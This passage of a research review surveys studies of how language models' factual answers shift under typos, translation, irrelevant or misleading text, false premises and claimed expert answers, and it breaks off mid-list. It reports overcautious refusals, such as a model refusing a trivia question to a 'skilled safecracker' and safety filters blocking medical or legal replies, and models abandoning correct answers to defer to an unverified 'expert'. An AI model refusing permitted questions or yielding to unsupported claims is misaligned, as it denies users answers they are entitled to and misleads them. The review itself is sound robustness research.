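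The results for typos support that suspicion. In the same tests, changes to single words, such as misspellings, extra spaces, and words run together or split apart, lowered accuracy by 6.5% to 9.4% for every model, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Real questions often contain such errors, and people can usually still understand them. The effect of adding stray characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks or blank lines, varied much more between models. Accuracy fell by less than 1% for GPT-5 but by nearly 22% for Llama-3.1-8B.

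Yu and colleagues compared rewordings that caused errors in Qwen2.5-3B with ones that did not. The harmful rewordings were slightly longer and more complex on average, but the two groups overlapped so heavily in word count and in how deeply their clauses were nested that a developer could not use those features to tell them apart.

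## What happens when the same question is asked in another language?

Language models usually answer factual questions less accurately in other languages than in English. Rewording mostly changed total scores by only a few points, but translation can cut accuracy by more than half, especially in small models and in languages such as Arabic and Korean. Researchers have recovered many of the lost answers without teaching the model anything new, so it still contains some of the missing facts.

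### What does translation change?

Translating a question often changes the names in it, which rewording normally does not. Croatia is "Chorwacja" in Polish and "Hırvatistan" in Turkish, and France is "フランス" in Japanese. To answer, a model has to connect the new name with facts that may appear in its training data only in another language.

Models are also trained on far more text in some languages than in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked simple factual questions in 17 languages. Gemma 12B, a Google model trained on many languages, answered 73% correctly on average, while OLMo 13B, trained mainly on English, answered 43% correctly.

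The number of tokens changes too. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used MKQA, a set of real Google questions that its makers translated into 26 languages. In the non-Latin scripts they tested, most answers began with a token of just one character, and answers took more tokens than in English. Models therefore had to get more tokens right to write the same name. The table shows closed-book accuracy for three models, on questions whose answers have at least two tokens:

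| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.9% | 52.4% | 43.3% |
| Spanish | 27.5% | 47.7% | 39.5% |
| Russian | 18.6% | 43.5% | 38.3% |
| Japanese | 17.6% | 38.5% | 35.2% |
| Chinese | 17.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| Korean | 12.9% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| Arabic | 9.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% |

Llama-3.1 8B answered about four times as many questions correctly in English as in Arabic, while Gemma-3 27B answered 1.4 times as many. The questions came from English-language searches, which probably favours English. A judge model graded the answers, and its grades matched one researcher's on 90% to 98% of a sample in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The sample didn't include Arabic, where accuracy was lowest.

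Even a faithful translation can change which answer is right. Someone who asks for "the emergency number" in German probably wants 112, while an American asking in English wants 911.

### Why can't token F1 be compared across languages?

The SQuAD script computes token F1 by splitting text into words at the spaces. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so the script would treat a short answer as one word and never give partial credit. Researchers often split the text into characters instead, which gives credit for matching characters rather than matching words.

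Suppose the correct answer is Tokyo and the model answers Kyoto:

| Language and unit | Reference | Answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, words | Tokyo | Kyoto | 0 |
| Japanese, split at spaces | 東京 | 京都 | 0 |
| Japanese, characters | 東京 | 京都 | 0.5 |

The two Japanese names share one of their two characters, so the same mistake gets half credit in Japanese and none in English. Grammar can instead lower the score of a correct answer. Polish nouns change their endings, so a model might correctly write "Bułgarią" where the reference has the dictionary form "Bułgaria", and F1 would give that word no credit.

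A gap of ten F1 points between English and Japanese could come entirely from the scoring. Comparing two models in the same language is safer because the same scoring rule applies to both. For comparisons between languages, a judge model that accepts translated and inflected names is better than F1, provided someone has checked its grading in each language.

### Agreeing in two languages, or being right in both

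Researchers use several measures of consistency across languages, and they can rank models in opposite orders. Three common ones are:

Symmetric agreement = questions with the same answer in both languages / all questions

Jaccard index = questions answered correctly in both / questions answered correctly in at least one

Directional consistency = questions answered correctly in both / questions answered correctly in English

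Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions in English and Turkish, and a model that gets a question wrong in both languages always gives the same wrong answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 60 | 15 |
| Right only in English | 20 | 10 |
| Right only in Turkish | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong in both languages | 10 | 70 |
| Symmetric agreement | 70% | 85% |
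| Jaccard index | 67% | 50% |
| Directional consistency | 75% | 60% |

Symmetric agreement favours Model B because it counts the 70 questions that Model B gets wrong in both languages as agreement. Directional consistency measures how many of the facts a model states correctly in English it also states correctly when the question is translated. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) chose directional consistency in *Fair Fact-Checking* because it gives no credit for answers that are wrong in both languages.

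Directional consistency does not count the ten questions that Model A answers correctly only in Turkish. It can also be high by luck, because a model that guessed at random on true-or-false claims in Turkish would still correctly judge about half of the claims it got right in English.

To compare free-form answers, researchers must also decide whether answers in different scripts mean the same thing. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) converted all answers into English before comparing them. It tested four fairly recent models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, and found unstable answers across languages. Part of the measured instability is probably noise, because it sampled only ten answers per fact at each temperature and varied the prompt template at random.

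### How large are the differences?

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on 2,619 facts from the KLAR dataset. Each prompt included three examples in the same language and ended with a question such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". They measured consistency across all 136 pairs of languages with the Jaccard index.

Gemma 12B had an average index of 0.78. It answered correctly in both languages for 64% of facts, and its average accuracy was 73%, so it was right in only one language for about 18% of facts (2 × (73 − 64)). The same calculation gives 38% for OLMo 13B, which had an index of 0.39. The share of facts that Gemma answered correctly in both languages rose from 35% with 1 billion parameters to 64% with 12 billion.

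In a study published in September 2026, Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters whether each of 1,500 claims in eight languages was true. They ranked the claims by how strongly the model preferred TRUE over FALSE and reported the AUROC, the chance that a random true claim ranks above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | English | Mean of the other seven languages | Arabic |
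|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.585 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.642 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.851 |

Llama-3B scored close to chance in Arabic, while Qwen-32B did nearly as well in Arabic as in English. The paper reports a mean score of 0.861 for DeepSeek-67B in languages other than English, but that figure matches the average of its scores without Arabic. Including Arabic lowers the mean to 0.830 and raises the average gap between English and the other languages, across all eight models, from the reported 0.046 to about 0.050.

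Directional consistency averaged 84.3%, so of every 100 claims the models judged correctly in English, they misjudged about 16 in translation. The paper describes the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but the 18 templates it lists are all encyclopedic statements. Nearly three quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would judge news in Arabic or Turkish.

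Reworded questions can also be compared within each language. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and an extended version of PopQA. They used other language models to write several versions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, and tested 11 models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. Their coherence score is the average similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to equivalent questions. Two of the Qwen3 models scored as follows:

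| Language | 80B: accuracy | 80B: coherence | 235B: accuracy | 235B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 57.2 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Italian | 36.6 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| German | 38.6 | 54.9 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| Chinese | 29.9 | 59.1 | 36.0 | 53.1 |
| Japanese | 28.8 | 56.7 | 32.9 | 51.8 |
| Vietnamese | 37.4 | 59.9 | 44.2 | 55.1 |

The larger model was more accurate but less coherent in all six languages. The 80B model was more coherent in Chinese than in English, even though its accuracy was 9 points lower in Chinese. Across the 11 models, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. For English alone, it was 0.64.

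Two answers can have similar embeddings but state different facts, so a count of correct answers is easier to interpret and closer to what a user needs. Campese and Lauriola also counted how many of nine versions of each question the Qwen3 models answered correctly. By that measure, Vietnamese was among the least consistent languages for the 235B model, although it had the highest coherence score.

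### Is the fact still inside the model?

A model can fail to answer a question in Japanese because it never learned the fact or because it can't recall it when asked in Japanese. Models also fail to recall learned facts when only one language is involved, but translation lets researchers check whether the same model can answer the question in English.

Liu and colleagues suspected that models often fail to connect a name in one language with the same person or place in another. They call this connection entity alignment and measured it by asking each model to translate the names in every fact, both the subject of the question (such as France) and the answer (Paris). Across language pairs, correct translation of subjects correlated with consistency at above 0.7 in every model. For answers, the correlation was above 0.5.

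More training text in a language probably improves both translation and factual recall, so a correlation like this doesn't show that poor alignment causes the errors. The scoring also links the two, because Liu and colleagues mark an answer correct only if it contains the expected name. If the reference spells that name unusually, a model would be marked wrong on both the translation and the question.

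They also found that when models couldn't translate either name in either direction, the models answered fewer than 10% of those facts correctly in both languages. But such facts are too rare to explain most failures in the better models, so translating a name correctly is clearly not enough to recall the fact. Gemma 12B failed to answer correctly in both languages in about 127,000 cases, and it had failed every translation in at most about 1,000 of them.

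Changing the prompt provides stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name to questions in other languages, as in "フランス (France)", and kept the rest of the wording the same. The table gives average accuracy and the Jaccard index before and after the change.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
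| Gemma 12B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The word "France" doesn't reveal the country's capital, so the extra correct answers probably came from facts the model had already learned. OLMo 13B gained the most, as one would expect from a model that learned its facts in English and has enough capacity to use them. Replacing the original name with the English one helped less than keeping both, and it lowered OLMo 1B's consistency from 0.27 to 0.24.

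Liu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the models, which converts the activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer) into a ranking of possible output tokens. When the prompt included the English name, the correct answer ranked higher in the later layers, both in the language of the question and in several others. This fits their explanation that the English name helps the model reach a representation shared between languages.

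Ahmad and colleagues tested whether a model's activations encode the truth of a claim even when the model judges the claim wrongly. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate true claims from false ones. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.523 for the model's own answers.

Across all eight models, the probe scored an average of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, a difference of about 0.026 before rounding. The models' own answers scored lower than the probe in every language, and this gap was about 0.021 larger outside English. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that slightly more than half of the difference between languages comes from weaker internal representations, and the rest from the models failing to turn the information they do represent into an answer.

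The probe had an advantage over the models because it learned from 750 labelled claims built from the same templates as the test claims. Some of its accuracy may come from patterns in those templates rather than facts the model would otherwise use. The probe has this advantage in English too, so the extra loss outside English is better evidence than the probe's high score alone.

### Rotating the activations towards English

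If the information is present but arranged differently, rearranging it should improve the answers. Ahmad and colleagues do this with a method called RoSh, short for rotation and shift. For each language, it changes the activations at up to three layers while leaving the model's weights alone:

new activation = (old activation − average for that language) × R + average for English

R is the rotation that brings the centred activations for 750 claims as close as possible to those for their English versions.

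Their small example represents each claim with two numbers, and the model's answer depends only on the first. In English, true claims are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false claims are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates true from false. In Arabic, true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and false claims are at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so only the second number separates them. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), moves (4, 7) to (−1, 2), and a clockwise quarter turn then moves it to (2, 1), the position of its English counterpart.

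RoSh raised Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841, and 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language improved. Directional consistency rose from 84.3% to 87.7%. RoSh helped much less with Arabic on Mistral-7B (0.585 to 0.674) and DeepSeek-67B (0.642 to 0.658). The paper reports that RoSh closes 75% of the gap on average, but the figure is about 68% when DeepSeek-67B's Arabic scores are included.

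The controls make the explanation more convincing. Average AUROC was 0.820 without rotation and rose to 0.853 with a rotation computed from correctly paired claims. It fell to 0.621 when each claim was paired with the wrong English claim before computing the rotation, and to 0.658 with a random rotation. A rotation can be undone exactly, so it can't add information about whether a new claim is true, and that information must already have been in the activations.

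RoSh also worked outside true-or-false claims. On the KLAR questions, it raised accuracy in four other languages by an average of 5.6 points for three models with 8 billion parameters. It needs paired texts in each language and access to the model's activations, so ordinary chatbot users can't apply it.

### Answering through another language

A user can try something similar with a prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to translate a question, answer it in the new language, and translate the answer back. In some tests the new language was always English, and in others the model chose it. The versions that used the most compute ran 13 separate attempts and took a majority vote.

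They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their detailed results for CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages, include these accuracies:

| Method | English questions | Japanese questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.5% | 39.3% | 54.6% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 72.6% | 52.6% | 62.1% |
| Translating into English | 66.5% | 67.2% | 66.2% |
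| Translating into a language the model chooses | 74.3% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Majority vote over 13 languages | 74.1% | 72.1% | 72.3% |

For English questions, most of the gain came from reasoning before answering. For Japanese questions, switching languages added much more than reasoning in Japanese. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, because a majority vote over 13 attempts in the question's own language reached only 61.2% overall.

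English isn't always the best language for a model to work through. In one example, a model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. It answered "University of Buenos Aires" when it worked through English, but gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, when it chose Spanish.

### Did consistency improve more than accuracy?

A more accurate model will usually also be more consistent across languages, since two correct answers to the same question agree. But in *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts in 12 languages and found that the method with the highest accuracy on familiar kinds of questions didn't produce the most consistent answers.

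Diskind and colleagues therefore tested whether their method raised consistency beyond its gain in accuracy. They took pairs of answers to the same question in two languages and sorted them by whether both answers were right, only one was, or both were wrong. They then calculated how consistent the new method would be if pairs in each group agreed as often as before:

Expected consistency = sum over the three groups of (old rate of agreement × new share of pairs)

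In this invented example, the new method moves many pairs into the "both right" group:

| Group | Old share of pairs | Old rate of agreement | New share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 98% | 65% |
| One right | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 30% | 15% |

Consistency was originally 49.7%. Better accuracy alone would raise it to 0.98 × 65 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.30 × 15 = 69.2%. If the measured consistency were 75%, something else would have to explain the remaining 5.8 percentage points.

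In the real test, consistency rose from 49.8% with direct answers to 74.1% with the vote over 13 languages, which was 6.0 points above the 68.1% expected from accuracy alone. Consistency was 70.8% when the model chose one language (66.4% expected) and 58.5% when it reasoned in the question's own language (56.8% expected). The differences were all statistically significant, but the tests seem to treat language pairs from the same question as independent, which would exaggerate the significance.

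The extra 6 points of agreement are probably less valuable than they look. Two correct answers should almost always agree, and a correct answer should almost never agree with a wrong one, so agreement had little room to rise in either case. Most of the increase must then come from pairs where both answers were wrong. A vote over the same 13 languages would produce the same mistake whatever language the user started from. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the method makes answers more reliable.

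### Could bad translations explain the gaps?

A mistranslated question can lower a model's accuracy even if the model would answer a correct translation correctly, and the studies differ in how well they rule this out. Campese and Lauriola checked 150 English and 150 Italian versions by hand and found about 95% of them equivalent. They didn't check the German, Chinese, Japanese or Vietnamese versions, so the lower Japanese accuracy could partly come from worse questions. They acknowledge they couldn't control for bias from the translating models.

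Ahmad and colleagues took their translations from an existing dataset without reviewing them. Some contain grammatical errors, such as "Chorwacja graniczy z Bułgaria" for "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria", where Polish requires "Bułgarią". The researchers also instructed models to answer TRUE or FALSE in English whatever the language of the claim, which may have made the task harder for some.

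The results suggest that translation errors explain only part of the gap. Every model received the same Arabic claims, and Qwen-32B scored 0.877 on them while DeepSeek-67B scored 0.642. If the translations had changed many true claims into false ones, Qwen-32B would have scored badly too. Clumsy grammar in the translations could still lower weaker models' scores more.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their remedy, RoSh, on a second dataset, mParaRel, to see whether it still worked when translation quality varied. The dataset's question templates come from five translation systems, and the test included only facts that Qwen3-8B got right in English. The model's accuracy in other languages was 94.7% with templates from Google's system but 72.5% with those from two of the others combined. This gap suggests that translation quality can matter a great deal, though the systems may also have covered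 different languages and facts. RoSh caused no significant loss with any system and added 1.4 points overall, which supports the remedy.

Software faults can also look like a language gap. DeepSeek-67B first appeared to do no better than chance in Chinese, with an AUROC of 0.501. Ahmad and colleagues found that its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, was deleting every Chinese character, so the model had received an empty prompt. Fixing the fault raised the AUROC to 0.855.

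## What happens when irrelevant or misleading text surrounds the question?

Added text lowers accuracy most when it points to a particular wrong answer. Thousands of random words usually change a model's overall accuracy by only one or two percentage points, although they change some individual answers. A true but misleading sentence can halve accuracy. One model's accuracy fell from 91% to 14% when it was given misleading medical text after its first answer.

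The table lists the main kinds of added text, roughly in order of how strongly they favour a wrong answer.

| Added text | Example | Does the question still determine the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text | Random strings of letters | Yes |
| Irrelevant facts | Unrelated web pages | Yes |
| Details about the asker | The asker is an orthodontist | Yes |
| True but misleading statement | A fact about a man's second marriage, when the question is about his first | Yes, but the statement can look like an answer |
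| False premise | "As we know", followed by something untrue | Usually, but a good reply also corrects the premise |
| Claimed answer | An expert chose option C | Yes, but the claim is evidence for a model that isn't sure |
| Challenge after a correct answer | A senior doctor disagrees | Yes, unless the challenge adds new facts |

If random letters change an answer, the answer was unstable, because the letters contain no information about the question. A model that switches to the option an expert supposedly chose is deferring to a source, which can be reasonable when its own answer is uncertain and nothing in the prompt shows that a researcher invented the expert.

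### Random words and unrelated text

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words made from random letters in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, at temperature 1.

For each question, the researchers calculated how much the share of correct answers changed:

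Change = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it

Instability = average size of the change, ignoring its direction

Worst-tail degradation = average drop over the 10% of questions that got worse the most

With only twenty samples, both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. The researchers estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without added text, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the measured instability was 5.8 points, of which 3.5 were noise. The figures below have been corrected in this way. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions.

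| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SimpleQA Verified | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | SimpleQA Verified | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | SimpleQA Verified | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
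| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Adding meaningless text left GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro unchanged to one decimal place, but its instability of 4.3 points means that it lost about 2 points on some questions and gained about 2 on others. Total accuracy changed by 2.1 points or less in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions include a substantial loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a gain of 8.5 points for Gemini.

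The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into two random halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently changed somewhat more, but the inconsistency hardly predicted whether the change would help or hurt. A developer therefore can't identify the affected questions by reading them or by testing a different model.

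Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer text also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.08 for 10 and 10,000 tokens. Testing with a short preface therefore does not reliably predict the effect of a long one.

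More realistic text also caused instability, whether it was random real tokens, unrelated web pages, or a conversation in which the model had already answered other questions from the same benchmark. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, possibly because they look so much like the task itself.

Reasoning before answering helped, especially on questions that require working something out. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA Verified. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier on MMLU-Pro, but raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce its worst-tail degradation. The kinds of error probably explain the difference between the benchmarks. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro, while 96% of its new errors on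 SimpleQA Verified were wrong facts, which are harder to catch by checking the work.

### Details about the person asking

People often mention who they are when they ask a question. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a short description of the asker in front of questions with objective answers. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee biologist for a question about a biologist, and others came at random from a large collection. The table shows some of the results. PubMedQA consists of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

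| Model | Question set | No description | Related asker | Unrelated asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | TriviaQA | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | SimpleQA | 12.2% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | TriviaQA | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | PubMedQA | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | SimpleQA | 22.2% | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PubMedQA | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

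Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the description of the asker made them sound gullible, and to 16.0% when it made them sound sceptical. Claude Sonnet 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, had a far larger drop.

Many of the lost answers were refusals rather than false statements. The researchers examined 2,000 cases where a random description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. One model wouldn't tell a "skilled safecracker" which country's parliament is called the Vouli, because it treated the question as a request for help with a crime. Another told an orthodontist that it couldn't answer a geography question because its own knowledge was limited to dentistry.

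The models' instructions already told them to be objective and focus on the question. With those instructions, an unrelated description lowered Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy on SimpleQA by 58% of its original value, compared with 89% without them. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy changed by 0.3% with the instructions and 22% without them.

The gains from related descriptions are harder to interpret because some of the descriptions contain hints. For example, one person asking where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine is described as writing a thesis about chronobiology in German universities, which narrows down the answer. The models also ran at their default settings, which normally involve sampling, so differences of about a point may be noise.

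### True statements that point to the wrong answer

For *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran in Farsi and English, each with a hint that is true but doesn't answer the question. One asks which country Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint says that he married a German student in 1931, without mentioning that this was his second marriage.

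The researchers tested nine models at temperature zero and told them to reply with only the number of an option. The average results were:

| Added text | English: correct | English: chose the hinted option | Farsi: correct | Farsi: chose the hinted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 22.7% | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| Misleading hint | 22.8% | 67.1% | 24.7% | 65.7% |
| Correct explanation | 96.8% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 2.4% |

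Accuracy in English fell by a net 25.5 points from 48.3, so at least half of the originally correct answers became wrong. Unlike pseudo-words, the hints moved answers predictably towards the option they suggested. The models relied heavily on whatever text they received, so explanations raised accuracy and misleading hints lowered it.

GPT-4o appears to be the least affected, but its results probably contain a copying error. Its Farsi scores without a hint are identical, to two decimal places, to its English scores with a hint, for both correct answers and hinted options.

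The models followed these hints, but when Shafiei and colleagues showed them each hint alone, they correctly called it true only about half the time or less. A hint changed a model's answer more often when the model had called that hint false or uncertain. The researchers treat this as a sign that models use statements they would reject in isolation. Another explanation is that a model that fails to identify a fact about Jamalzadeh's marriages as true probably has little information about his wives either, so a hint changes its answer more easily.

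Someone who didn't know the answer might well choose Germany too. The prompt introduces the hint as "a piece of information", and people normally supply information because it is relevant. A failure is clearer when the model answered correctly without the hint, but the published results don't include separate figures for those questions.

### False premises

A false premise is an untrue statement that a question takes for granted. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts with false premises, 200 about health and 100 each about finance and law. Half the prompts in each field are basic and half are advanced. Each prompt opens with "As we know" and a false statement, followed by a question.

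The score measures whether the model corrects the false premise. GPT-5-mini graded each reply on whether a reader would realise from it that the premise was false. People checked a fifth of these grades and agreed with 90% to 95% of them.

A reply can therefore answer the question correctly and still fail. One prompt contains the false statement that the first successful organ transplant was a heart, followed by the question of who performed the first successful heart transplant. The error doesn't change who the surgeon was, and five of the six models failed to correct it. Another prompt pairs a false claim about the cash-to-revenue ratio with a question about what a high debt-to-equity ratio means, and all six models failed it. Leaving a false statement uncorrected is still a fault, particularly in medicine, but these scores don't measure how often a false premise leads to a wrong answer.

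In a separate test, the researchers counted the correct facts in Qwen3-30B's replies. They averaged 7.70 correct facts with a false premise and 7.65 without one, so the false premises didn't make the replies less informative overall.

The benchmark's best-known result is an average of 94.7% for Qwen3-Next-80B. This figure excludes questions for which a model gave no meaningful reply because its output was empty, repeated the prompt, or contained stray formatting instructions.

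| Model | All responses | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 76.8% |

If any model failed to reply properly to a question, Szelestey and colleagues removed that question for every model. This kept the questions the same across models, but it also removed the ones on which Qwen3-Next-80B did worst. The reported percentages imply that 225 of the 400 questions remained. Qwen3-Next-80B corrected the premise in 213 of those and in 291 of the full 400, so it corrected only 78 of the 175 removed questions, or 45%. GPT-5 corrected 154 of those 175, or 88%.

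The 94.7% is a fair estimate of how often Qwen3-Next-80B corrects a false premise on questions that all six models can handle. For someone who needs an answer every time, 73.3% is a better estimate, although a different software setup might prevent some of the failures. Many failures occurred on prompts about police powers, pregnancy or mental health, where the researchers suspect that safety filters blocked the reply.

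### Claims about what someone else answered

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested a more direct kind of misleading text. They took 1,000 English questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from IndicMMLU-Pro, a version in Indian languages. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and told the model that an expert, a majority of people, another AI assistant or a student had chosen it. They used the same wrong option for every supposed source.

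The main measure covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the claim. It is the share of those answers that switched to the named wrong option, excluding invalid replies. The models ran at temperature 0 without extended reasoning and had to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Another AI | Student | Majority | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
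| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% |

Overall, 41.1% of the correct answers switched when the source was an expert and 12.5% when it was a majority. Both sentences named the same option and, in English, used the same verb, so the difference most likely comes from how the source was described. The student column is harder to compare because its sentence used "guessed" instead of "chose".

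Small figures such as Claude's 1.3% may be noise. The researchers included a control with a harmless extra sentence, but didn't report how often it moved a correct answer to the same wrong option. Noise is much less likely to explain 41%, since random changes would spread across all the wrong options.

#### When should a model change its answer?

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of p_A and option B a probability of p_B. A source that is right a share r of the time then says the answer is B. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the other n − 1 options, the new odds of B against A are:

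Odds of B against A = (p_B / p_A) × r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives A a 70% probability and each other option 10%, then reads a source that says the answer is B. If the source is right 90% of the time, its claim multiplies the odds of B over A by 27. B becomes almost four times as likely as A, so the model should switch. If the source is right half the time, the odds are multiplied by only 3 and A stays ahead. Random words leave the odds unchanged, so they should never change the answer.

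Ravikiran and Vohra also told the models how reliable the source was, which makes it possible to see whether they respond in roughly this way:

| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma abandoned more correct answers than the other models did to follow the 90% source, but it also distinguished best between reliable and unreliable sources. Qwen3-32B followed a source that was usually wrong as often as one that was usually right, which is hard to defend however uncertain the model was. GPT-5.4 changed few answers in any condition. Whether it should have changed more depends on how confident it was, which the study didn't measure.

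Deferring to experts can also raise accuracy. The models answered 84.9% of questions correctly when the supposed expert named the right option, compared with 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 49.9% with a harmless sentence. Following such experts would improve accuracy if they were right more than about 36% of the time, since 0.36 × 84.9 + 0.64 × 30.0 ≈ 50. Real experts' mistakes may be more tempting than a randomly chosen wrong option, so the threshold could be higher. Anyone can type "a subject expert chose option C" into a prompt, so a claim without reasons or a source to check deserves less weight than a verified one.

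Models switched more often on questions that other models also got wrong. In English, the rate was 6.6% on easy questions and 27.8% on hard ones, which is consistent with models deferring more when they are less sure. Difficulty may also partly explain why Claude switched on 3.8% of the English questions but 24.0% of the Tamil ones, because the questions in Indian languages weren't translations of the English ones and were harder on average.

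None of these claims came from the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models (2026)* treats agreeing with a user and deferring to an outside source as separate behaviours. It compares prompts where a note attributes a wrong answer to a "verified source" with prompts where a user who claims to be an expert gives the same answer. Results for claims from an outside source may not hold for claims from the user, or vice versa.

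### Challenges after a correct answer

In a conversation, misleading text can also arrive after the model has answered. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, built a test of this called MedQA-Followup from 1,273 medical exam questions. Each model first answered the question normally, at temperature zero. It then received one of three kinds of follow-up:

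- a neutral request to reconsider, such as to double-check the reasoning
- a report that someone else, such as a senior clinician, believed a particular wrong answer
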